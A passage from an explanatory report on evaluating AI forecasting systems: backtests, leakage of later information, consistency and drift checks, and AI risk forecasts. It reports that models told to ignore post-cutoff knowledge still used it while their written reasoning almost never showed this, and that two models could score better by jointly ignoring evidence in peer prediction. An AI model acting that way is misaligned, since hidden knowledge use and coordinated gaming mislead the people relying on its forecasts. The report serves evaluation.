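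A method, or a line of models from one developer, can have a long record. Cassi AI kept roughly the same design between January and July 2026 while it improved how its system gathers information. A supplier could say it has forecast the same way since 2024, even though every model inside its system has changed. The board would then have to decide how much of the old record to credit to the new system.

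Averaging the whole record is usually a poor way to decide. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares ways of predicting AI models' future benchmark scores. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, repeating the latest result as the prediction gave an average error 45.1% smaller than predicting the mean of all past results.

The Metaculus scores show the same pattern less clearly. Predicting each season's score from the previous season's gives an average error of 6.7 points, compared with 8.4 points when using the mean of all earlier seasons. But the previous season's score was a worse predictor than the mean in spring 2026, when the bots suddenly improved. Recent results should get more weight, although a line of models can still abruptly improve or decline.

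Applying an AI forecaster's record to a new version is most reasonable when the supplier has replaced only one part of the system, the questions and lead times are similar, and both versions have answered the same questions. The supplier should therefore run both versions side by side while the old model is still available, using ten-year questions as well as shorter-term ones.

This comparison is useful even before any outcome is known. If the old version gives a probability f, the new one gives g and the outcome is o, their Brier scores on that question differ by (f − g)(f + g − 2o). The second factor is always between −2 and 2, so if the two versions' forecasts are on average 1 percentage point apart, their average Brier scores can't differ by more than 0.02. When the old version's forecasts resolve years later, its score will therefore also be evidence of the new version's accuracy.

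If the two versions often disagree, the new one needs its own record. The board also should not carry over a score that came from copying market prices, since its own question has no market, or apply a score from monthly questions to ten-year ones. Known weaknesses should carry over, however. If a line of models has underestimated AI progress for several years, the board should assume that the newest model does too until the supplier shows otherwise.

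ForecastBench should provide its first ten-year scores for AI models in July 2034. These scores will be for models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo.

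## Testing on past events whose outcomes are known

The board can't wait until 2034, but the supplier could test its system on past events. In a backtest, a tester gives a forecasting system only the information that people had on some past date, asks it about later events and scores the answers. This is the only way to check an AI system's ten-year forecasts against outcomes in 2026. The tester could take documents from before 2012 and ask whether each of the country's water authorities would meet demand in every year through 2025. The lead time would be fourteen years, as in the board's question, and all the outcomes are known.

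Unfortunately, many of those outcomes are probably also in the training data of every leading AI model.

### How to run a backtest

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, a backtest that illustrates the steps. The tester first chooses a forecast date, which must be later than the end of every tested model's training data. FABench uses 1 July 2026.

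The tester then limits the AI to sources as they stood before the forecast date. FABench's archive holds 20.1 million captures of news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, all in versions from before that date. Its search tool ranks pages using word counts from the archive alone, so later events can't raise a page's rank.

The questions have to be ones that somebody could have asked at the time. FABench takes many of them from calendars of scheduled announcements and sets the thresholds by a fixed rule. One question was whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. For water plans, the tester could use every plan the regulator had on file at the end of 2011. A list drawn from news reports of shortages would contain too many failures. FABench isn't entirely free of hindsight, because some of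 its questions were written when the outcomes were already visible.

The baselines must also use only data available at the time of the forecast. The base rate should come from plans that ended before 2012, and the trend from demand figures as they stood then. Original figures can be hard to find once they have been revised. For example, the energy company Enron restated several years of earnings, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

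The best AI agent in FABench, built on GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.173, compared with 0.209 without sources to search. The score of 0.173 is 31% lower than the score from always answering 50%. On 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, the leading agents were about as accurate as the market. But the paper appeared in October 2026, so no lead time was longer than about four months.

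### Answers in the training data

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka, Goel, Geiping and Tramèr, describes several ways later information can leak into a backtest. The simplest is through the training data. For a model trained in 2025, that data covers the pandemic and every major drought since 2012, so the model's "forecast" from 2012 may be partly recall of what happened.

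Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't fully stop it from using that knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions. Some had settled before any model's training data ended, and the rest after every model's data ended. When told to use only knowledge from before 2023, the models still did much better on the older questions. If the instruction had worked, they should have done about equally well on both sets, but it removed only 48% of the gap.

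The newer questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training data, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21). Relative to always answering 50%, the late-2024 scores represent a skill of 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 18% for GPT-5.1, so a leak of this kind can more than double a system's apparent skill.

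Reading a system's reasoning does not reliably show whether it used knowledge of later events. Almost 99% of the written reasoning from models trained to reason at length did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger performance gap between old and new questions than the other models did.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that models learn heavily reported events more deeply. The authority might get a cleaner test from its own unpublished records, such as leakage in each district since 2012, although the model would still have learned about the weather and economy of those years.

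The stated end of a model's training data isn't a safe cutoff either, because the data may include later events. One version of GPT-4o had a stated end date of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had already discussed a possible meeting. A model's release date is a safer cutoff, provided the supplier doesn't later add news to the model's instructions.

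These limits allow only short lead times in a clean backtest. FutureSearch gives April 2026 as the end of GPT-6 Astra's training data, so by December 2026 a clean backtest of that model can have a lead time of about eight months at most. It would add data on skill only at short lead times.

### Later information in search results

A system that can search the web may find later information even if its model never learned it. Many testers have relied on search engines' date filters to prevent this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked these filters on about 390 settled Metaculus questions.

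| Search engine | Questions with a page that strongly suggested the answer | Questions with a page that stated the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 71% | 41% |
| DuckDuckGo | 81% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. A database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 included launches up to 2023. Other pages showed newer links beside an old article. Missing information could also reveal the answer. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

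On 93 questions, an AI model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with strong leaks. The researchers chose these questions because at least one page stated the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. But leaks were more common for older questions. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. The share would probably be even higher for a search restricted to 2011.

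Even an unchanged page can leak information about later events through its rank in search results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

Some testers use an AI model to screen live search results. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) does this for search snippets and full pages. According to Wang and colleagues, its filter has access to the correct answer, and it once withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations because the forecast had come true. Such screening can make a system look worse than it is.

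The reviewer in FABench, which is shown neither the question nor the answer, withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages to keep out later information. A more careful review of 3,087 pages found 14 with later information that it had missed. With the frozen archive alone, agents still got about four-fifths of the improvement that searching gave them, so leaks from live pages probably explain little of their accuracy.

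### Questions that give the answer away

"Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021, but it isn't fair in a backtest run in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could know the answer only if it was no. Asking whether a 2011 water plan that runs to 2040 will succeed has the same flaw, because the answer can be known early only if the plan fails.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another had this flaw. They recommend using a question only if testers could already have confirmed any of its possible answers.

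Questions written from old news stories can give away their answers, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so a forecaster can guess that the answer is yes. After training on such a dataset, a small language model from 2021 picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time without reading any background documents, compared with 25% for random guessing.

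*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting model trained on questions written from news stories. More than 40% of the selected questions gave away the answer, even though the instructions for writing them prohibited this. A second AI model rewrote the revealing passages. Without this step, training made the forecasting model worse.

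### Backtests built on frozen archives

Several recent benchmarks avoid live search by saving the sources in advance. *Bench to the Future* (2025) had 299 questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages saved when the question was written. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from late 2025 that FutureSearch archived with about 15 million documents. The third edition has 2,386 questions from April and May 2026. *FutureSim* (2026) replays the first three months of 2026 from an archive of 7.4 million news articles, with 330 questions to answer along the way.

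A frozen archive doesn't stop leaks through the model. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use later knowledge on the questions from October 2025. Claude Opus 5 posed a similar risk in the third edition, because its training data ran to May 2026. FutureSearch therefore ran four checks that the board could also ask its supplier to run:

- It asked the model about five hard-to-guess events from May 2026, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby. The model got none right.
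- It checked whether the model's lead over its rivals was largest on questions that settled soonest, which the model was most likely to have seen. It wasn't.
- It looked for an unusual number of near-certain forecasts and found fewer than for most other models.
- It read the sources behind the model's biggest wins and found that the important ones all predated the questions.

FutureSearch found no sign that the model had been exposed to the outcomes, but the model may still have benefited from having better information about the spring's news than the others tested.

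FutureSearch's search tool runs a live Google search and then removes pages that aren't in its archive, so today's rankings can still influence what the system reads. None of these benchmarks has a lead time longer than a few months. The news crawl behind FABench and *FutureSim* began in 2016, so it is only now becoming old enough for a ten-year backtest.

### Why a good benchmark result may not carry over

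Paleka and colleagues also describe problems that remain after a tester has stopped every leak. A system may copy human forecasts it finds in its sources. The topics may be unrepresentative, too. In one count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, half came from a single database of armed conflicts. Skill at predicting conflicts may not extend to predicting water demand.

Judging by calibration alone can also favour the less informed forecaster, as it would with forecasters A and C. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming the next pope is perfectly calibrated. Another who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others looks badly calibrated, but her Brier score is 14% better.

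The most serious problem for long-range tests is that one cause can affect many outcomes. Suppose a single hidden coin toss sets the chance of every event in a test to either two-thirds or one-third. A forecaster who can't see the coin should give each event a 50% chance.

| Every forecast | Expected Brier score if the true chance is 2/3 | Expected Brier score if the true chance is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
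| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score over both cases but not the best score in either one. If the supplier tries 20 versions of its system on the same decade and sells the one that scores best, that version may be the one that happened to assume a wet decade. The remedy is to test on several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each.

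Repeated tuning creates a similar bias, because developers can adjust a system until it fits outcomes they already know. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) tests a method for spotting new research fields. Its developers had seen the results for 2017 to 2022 while building the method. The paper reports these results separately from its sealed forecasts, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Any claim about future accuracy rests on the sealed forecasts alone. According to *Fake Date Tests* (2026), the past accuracy of language models' economic forecasts may not reflect their future accuracy, even if nothing has leaked.

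### Models trained only on old text

The surest way to keep later events out of a model is to train it only on text from before the forecast date. *NoLBERT* (2025) uses text from 1976 to 1995. Yan, Tang and colleagues trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2024 (*DatedGPT*, 2026). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford used a 1930 cutoff (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues used an even earlier cutoff for TypewriterLM, and they also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models built by economic historians (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026).

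| Model | Training text ends | Parameters | Training text, in tokens (word pieces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT (12 models) | Each year, 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion each |
| Ranke-4B (several models) | Between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |

Even these models can pick up information from after their cutoff dates. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one has picked up some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. This can happen because old documents may have wrong dates or modern introductions. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a series that began before 1913 but continued long afterwards. The library catalogue gave only the series'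 starting year.

In one test, a version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 0.1% of events after 1913, but also only 6.2% of events before 1913. The low score on later events is therefore weak evidence that little information about them leaked into the training data. The training data may cover those events even if the model can't describe and date them correctly.

None of these projects appears to have published scored probability forecasts at lead times of years or decades. The closest is a measure of surprise, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the text of a short description of a later event. For talkie, surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This doesn't test forecasting skill in the usual sense, because a description can be surprising just for its new vocabulary, and the measure doesn't compare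 the event happening with it not happening. Other evidence is anecdotal. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

These models are also much weaker than the system the board has to judge. On easy school science questions, talkie got 56% right, while a modern model less than a third of its size got 77%. One reason is the poor quality of their training text. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on standard machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions.

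*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He et al., 2025) treats the accuracy of models trained only on text from before a cutoff date as a conservative lower bound on how much can be predicted without leaked information about later events. If a small model trained only on text up to 2013 could predict water demand in 2023 better than a trend line, a stronger model with the same information probably could too. The stronger model might still be poorly calibrated, though, and it might succeed even if the small model failed.

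### Hindcasts and the shortage of decades

Climate scientists test ten-year predictions with backtests called hindcasts. They start a physical model from the ocean and atmospheric conditions of a past date, run it forward and compare the results with observations. They usually repeat this for many start dates, going back to about 1960. They also compare the results with runs that don't start from the observed conditions, because much of a model's apparent skill can come from simply reproducing the warming trend.

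Leakage is a smaller problem for climate models than for AI models. A climate model consists mainly of physical equations and is not trained on news reports, although scientists adjust some of its settings using observations from the decades used to test it.

The shortage of separate decades affects both fields. Starting a ten-year hindcast every year from 1960 to 2015 gives 56 hindcasts, but at most six of them cover periods that don't overlap. If the hindcasts predict ten-year averages and the yearly values are independent, averages that start k years apart have a correlation of 1 − k/10 for k up to 10, and the 56 hindcasts provide about as much evidence as six independent ones. Running each hindcast many times with slightly different starting conditions shows how uncertain the model is, but it doesn't add any outcomes to compare the model with.

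An AI system can answer many questions about each decade, but each additional question about the same decade adds less information. Suppose any two outcomes in the same decade have a correlation of 0.05 and outcomes in different decades are independent. The formula for the effective number of outcomes then shows that 1,000 questions about one decade are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Spreading the 1,000 questions evenly over five decades raises that to about 91, enough for the earlier test that needed 85.

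Models trained on old text don't yet allow tests over five separate recent decades. The DatedGPT models for 2013, 2014 and 2015 are old enough for ten-year tests, but their test periods all include 2016 to 2023, so the COVID-19 pandemic would affect all three.

### What a good or bad result is worth

Leaks usually improve a system's score, so a bad result is more informative than a good one when the test may have leaked. In an invented example, the board starts with a 30% belief that the AI system has real skill at ten years. In a clean test, a skilled system would pass 80% of the time and an unskilled one 5% of the time. In a leaky test, those figures rise to 95% and 70%. Bayes' rule gives the board's belief after each result:

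| Test | Belief in skill if the system passes | Belief in skill if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87% | 8% |
| Leaky | 37% | 7% |

Failing either test should make the board very doubtful, but passing the leaky test barely changes its view. Before relying on a failure, the board should check that the archive contained the documents a forecaster would have had, and that no single freak event spoiled most of the forecasts.

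The 87% would apply only to the system, subjects and lead time in the test. No clean fourteen-year test of the supplier's current system is possible in 2026. A clean test over several months can give the board some reason to trust the system's forecasts a few months ahead, and a clean ten-year test of an older model could show that some distant outcomes are predictable. Neither test would show that the 60% is well calibrated. But if the current system can't predict better than the base rate known in 2011, even though its training data covers much of the following decade, the board has good reason to use the base rate instead of the system's forecast for 2040.

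## Checks that need no outcome

Some errors are visible before anyone knows the outcome. If the AI system gives a 60% chance that the authority will avoid a shortage through 2040 and, in a separate session, a 50% chance that it will have one, at least one forecast must be wrong. The board can look for such contradictions before it votes. It can also check whether the system revises its forecasts as a rational forecaster would, and whether other forecasters agree with it.

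### Probabilities that contradict each other

The laws of probability link the answers to related questions. These examples use the invented figures for the water plan.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | A 60% chance of no shortage means a 40% chance of a shortage |
| An event can't be more likely than another event that it implies | A shortage by 2030 is at most as likely as a shortage by 2040 |
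| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 80% (reservoir on time) × 98% (within budget if on time) = 78.4% (both) |
| A forecast is the weighted average of its conditional forecasts | 0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 58% = 90% (within budget) |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested AI models on ten consistency rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. To put violations of different rules on one scale, they calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities.

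Suppose the water system has to buy and sell £1 contracts at prices equal to its stated probabilities. A trader sells it a contract for 60p that pays £1 if there is no shortage, and another for 50p that pays £1 if there is a shortage. She collects £1.10, pays out £1 on exactly one of the contracts and keeps 10p whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when the probabilities are consistent with one another.

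In Paleka and colleagues' version, prices move as the trader bets, and her reward depends on the logarithm of the change in price. If a model gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit is:

Profit = −2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The measure is about 0.01 for 60% and 50%, which is the level at which the researchers count a forecast as failing. It is 0.057 for 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points away from 100%, because the measure penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 100%.

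A violation also proves that a better forecast was available. If the system had given 55% and 45% instead of 60% and 50%, its average Brier score on the two versions of the question would have been 0.0025 lower whether or not a shortage happened. That gain is tiny. The contradiction matters more as a sign that the system may be making larger errors that no rule of logic can detect.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

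Paleka and colleagues ran these checks on eight AI models from 2024, some with more than one prompt. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles and had all been resolved by late August 2024, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
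|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The impressive figure of 0.92 is the highest of ten, and the study covered few forecasters. With all ten checks combined, consistency predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting did. The researchers acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The relationship should therefore be weaker when a board compares two equally capable systems.

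*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 15 newer models. Andrews and Sarkar asked each model for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's return on the next trading day, one event per session. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two ranges that don't overlap and 81.67% to the two combined, although the two add up to 78.33%. A trader could guarantee an average profit of about 0.2p per £1 staked against the most consistent model and 20p against the least consistent. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings by Brier score and by guaranteed profit had a correlation of 0.91.

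Consistency is weaker evidence of accuracy when a system has been designed to pass the checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be one reason that check tracked accuracy better than most. The researchers also built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules used for the corrections, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

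The way a tester asks the questions also affects how many contradictions appear. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to one model in a single session, its contradictions almost disappeared. When they added an irrelevant remark to each question, such as that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, the contradictions increased, in the worst cases about tenfold. The board should ask related questions in separate sessions and vary the wording. It should also write the questions itself, so that the supplier can't prepare the answers.

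These checks can also be run on forecasts made years ahead. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.8p, 0.7p and 0.8p per £1 respectively. This was about four times the profit for next-day questions, but it was no higher at ten years than at two. The longer-range questions were also more complicated, which could explain the increase over next-day questions. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that settle by the end of 2028. Those outcomes could show whether consistency still correlates with accuracy at lead times of up to four years.

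### Forecasts that drift or swing

A rational forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If she says 60% today but expects to say 70% next year, she already has a reason to say 70% today. Her current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts she might give later. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested AI models for predictable drift. They recorded a model's forecast at the start and end of its written reasoning and fitted a straight line:

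Change in forecast = slope × starting forecast + constant

The slope should be zero. A positive slope means that forecasts that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the reasoning entrenches the model's first impression. With a slope of 0.1, a forecast that starts at 80% gains 6 percentage points more on average than one that starts at 20%. He et al. found positive slopes across most models, prompts and subjects, and forecasting questions were among the worst affected. Models with steeper slopes also tended to have worse Brier scores. The test covers only changes of mind within a single answer, though, and it relied on a second AI model to judge the first one's confidence at each stage.

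Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, test the size of revisions as well as their direction. A forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. Uncertainty here is p(1 − p), the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast. If p is the current forecast and q the next one, then for a rational forecaster:

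Expected value of (q − p)² = p(1 − p) − expected value of q(1 − q)

This follows from the absence of drift. If q equals p on average, both sides reduce to the average of q² minus p². Over a series of revisions, the expected sum of the squared changes therefore equals the expected total fall in uncertainty.

Suppose the system gives the chance of a shortage by 2040 as 0.30, 0.20, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40 in five successive years.

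| Revision | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.20 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.0225 | −0.0675 |
| 0.35 to 0.25 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.0225 | −0.0525 |
| Total | 0.0650 | −0.0300 |

The forecasts moved by 0.065 in total, but uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), rose from 0.21 to 0.24. The reduction in uncertainty was therefore −0.03, and movement exceeded it by 0.095.

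That proves little, because the equality holds only on average. A perfectly rational forecaster could move through the same five numbers after a wet winter, a dry one and then another of each. Suppose the supplier has 100 such sequences on unrelated questions, and the excess varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.10. An excess of 0.095 in one sequence would be unremarkable, but an average excess of 0.095 over all 100 would be more than nine standard errors from zero, too far to plausibly be chance. This check works before any of the questions have settled, so an archive of ten-year forecasts can reveal a system that overreacts to news even when it is too early to calculate Brier scores.

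Noise in its answers can make a good system fail. AI models often give slightly different answers to the same question, which adds movement without adding information. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both tests to AI agents, notes that noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to movement per revision. If σ is 5 percentage points, four revisions add 0.02. The board can estimate σ by asking the same question repeatedly on one day, and reduce it by averaging the answers.

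The other mistake is to drop questions that settle early. Suppose a plan fails if there is a shortage, and the risk of one is the same every year. A 60% chance of success over fourteen years should then rise to 77% after seven years without a shortage. A tester who looks only at plans that are still going will see their forecasts drift upwards and wrongly call the drift irrational. The test has to include the plans that have already failed, with a final forecast of zero.

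A system that never revises its forecast will pass, because it shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty. Passing is therefore informative only if the system had important news to react to. The rule against drift can also be used to train a model to anticipate its own later forecasts.

### Scoring forecasters on each other's forecasts

When an outcome is decades away, organisers can still score a forecaster on how well she predicts what other forecasters will say, a method called reciprocal scoring. If she believes the others are well informed and trying to be accurate, she can expect the arguments that should persuade her to persuade them too, so she has a reason to look for good evidence. But if she expects the others to repeat a popular figure, she can score better by repeating it too.

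Peer prediction, a more elaborate method, uses each person's report to predict someone else's. Suppose a reservoir site is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and two engineers, Ann and Bob, inspect it separately, each with an 80% chance of judging it correctly. If Ann finds it sound, there is a 68% chance that Bob does too (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If she finds it unsound, there is a 32% chance that Bob finds it sound. The organiser uses Ann's report to choose between these two forecasts of Bob's report, then gives her the Brier score of the chosen forecast.

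| What the engineers do | Ann's expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.218 |
| Ann reports the opposite of what she found, Bob is honest | 0.347 |
| Both always say "sound" | 0.102 |

If Bob is honest, Ann scores best by being honest too. But both would score higher if they ignored the site and always said "sound". Two AI models with the same tendencies could get this higher score without intending to collude.

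The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried reciprocal scoring on real long-range questions. It paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results for events by 2100:

| Group | Median chance of a catastrophe | Median chance of human extinction |
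|---|---|---|
| Subject experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

Participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities to every kind of catastrophe. This may be because people tend to assume that others share their views, so someone with an unusually high estimate will probably guess too high for the group as well. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Their own forecasts could still be right, so the pattern does not establish that lower estimates are more accurate. The institute plans to use outcomes up to 2050 to test whether people who predict others well also forecast distant events well.

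Four months of discussion and the bonuses changed few minds. Karger and colleagues argue that this would be puzzling if participants weighed the evidence rationally, but less puzzling if they wanted to confirm their views on questions where nobody could soon prove them wrong. Some participants instead blamed having to argue through slow written comments.

### When models agree

Persistent disagreement between models proves that at least one of them is wrong. If one model gives the water plan a 40% chance of success and another gives it 80%, at least one of them is off by 20 percentage points or more. Agreement proves much less, because models can make the same mistakes.

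Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

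The models are unlikely to have information the researchers lack. Developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes the published survey results, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments. Models released since March 2026 agreed even more closely than older ones. Their answers may be better grounded, or the models may just share more training data.

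The formula for the effective number of outcomes can be used to estimate how little a large group of similar models adds. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between models' errors. At that correlation, four models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and 241 models to about 1.6. These estimates are rough because some of the correlation comes from questions whose outcomes would have surprised anyone.

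Adding more opinions can reduce accuracy. Wilson found that teams of 30 or more bots did worse than a team of the ten best. Different kinds of forecaster can also be wrong at the same time, as most were about recent AI progress. According to Todd, the main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. A board that followed the majority would have been further from the truth than one that followed those leaders.

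If three rival systems support the water plan, the board should find out what they relied on. Three forecasts that all cite the same consultant's estimate of building costs amount to one piece of evidence about costs. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the systems had used different sources.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook in September 2026. It is a public set of AI forecasts that extends much further than fourteen years ahead. Nobody can score its long-range forecasts yet, but all three kinds of check apply to them. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5) estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The headline figure is the median of their forecasts.

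Totals for different dates are hard to compare, so it helps to convert them into yearly rates:

Yearly rate = 1 − [(1 − later total) ÷ (1 − earlier total)]^(1 ÷ years between)

The table applies this to the forecasts of 10 September 2026. The last column is the yearly rate for any cause minus the yearly rate for AI.

| Period ending | Total, caused by AI | Total, any cause | Yearly rate, AI | Yearly rate, other causes |
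|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.29% | 0.10% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.14% | 0.10% |

The forecasts pass the simplest logical checks. The totals rise with time, and a catastrophe caused by AI is never more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. The yearly rates are harder to assess, because the rate for AI increases about fourteenfold after the first year, doubles after 2030 and halves after 2050.

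The yearly risk might rise because today's AI systems may be unable to kill hundreds of millions of people, while those of the 2030s and 2040s may be able to. It might later fall because people learn to control AI, but the average can also fall when the risk within each possible future stays constant. Suppose AI carries a yearly risk of 2.4% from 2031 in 14.5% of possible futures and no risk in the rest. The total risk is then about 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, close to the Outlook's figures. The average yearly risk falls because the longer the world survives, the more likely it is to be in one of the safe futures.

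None of this explains the last column, where the yearly rate for other causes, such as nuclear wars and natural pandemics, is six times as high between late 2027 and 2030 as in the next twelve months, then falls by almost half. Rounding could account for some of the jump, since the first figure could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.04%. The institute also takes each median separately, so the medians can look inconsistent even if each model's answers are consistent. But the models may simply give a small round number for any short period and a larger one for any long period, without working out what happens in between. That could also explain part of the rise in AI risk. The institute could test this by asking about each year from 2027 to 2030 in separate sessions.

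It could also ask for the answers in a different form. In a public survey for the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The difference between 0.01% and 0.14% is too uncertain to rely on until the models give similar answers when asked "one chance in how many?"

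The Outlook's conditional forecasts can also be checked for consistency. Given unusually fast AI progress over the next six months, the models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The 0.47% should average over faster and slower progress, so the forecasts for slower progress must be below it. If the 0.67% applies to the faster half of the possibilities, the slower half should average about 0.27%.

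Testers can also apply the movement test to these forecasts, because the models forecast again every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). For a rational forecaster who now says 6%, the expected movement (the sum of squared changes) between now and 2050 is 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.056. A forecast that moved up or down by one percentage point each week would reach that total in eleven years. The institute will also replace models as better ones appear. Testers should analyse each model separately, because a jump on the day of a replacement is not evidence of new dangers.

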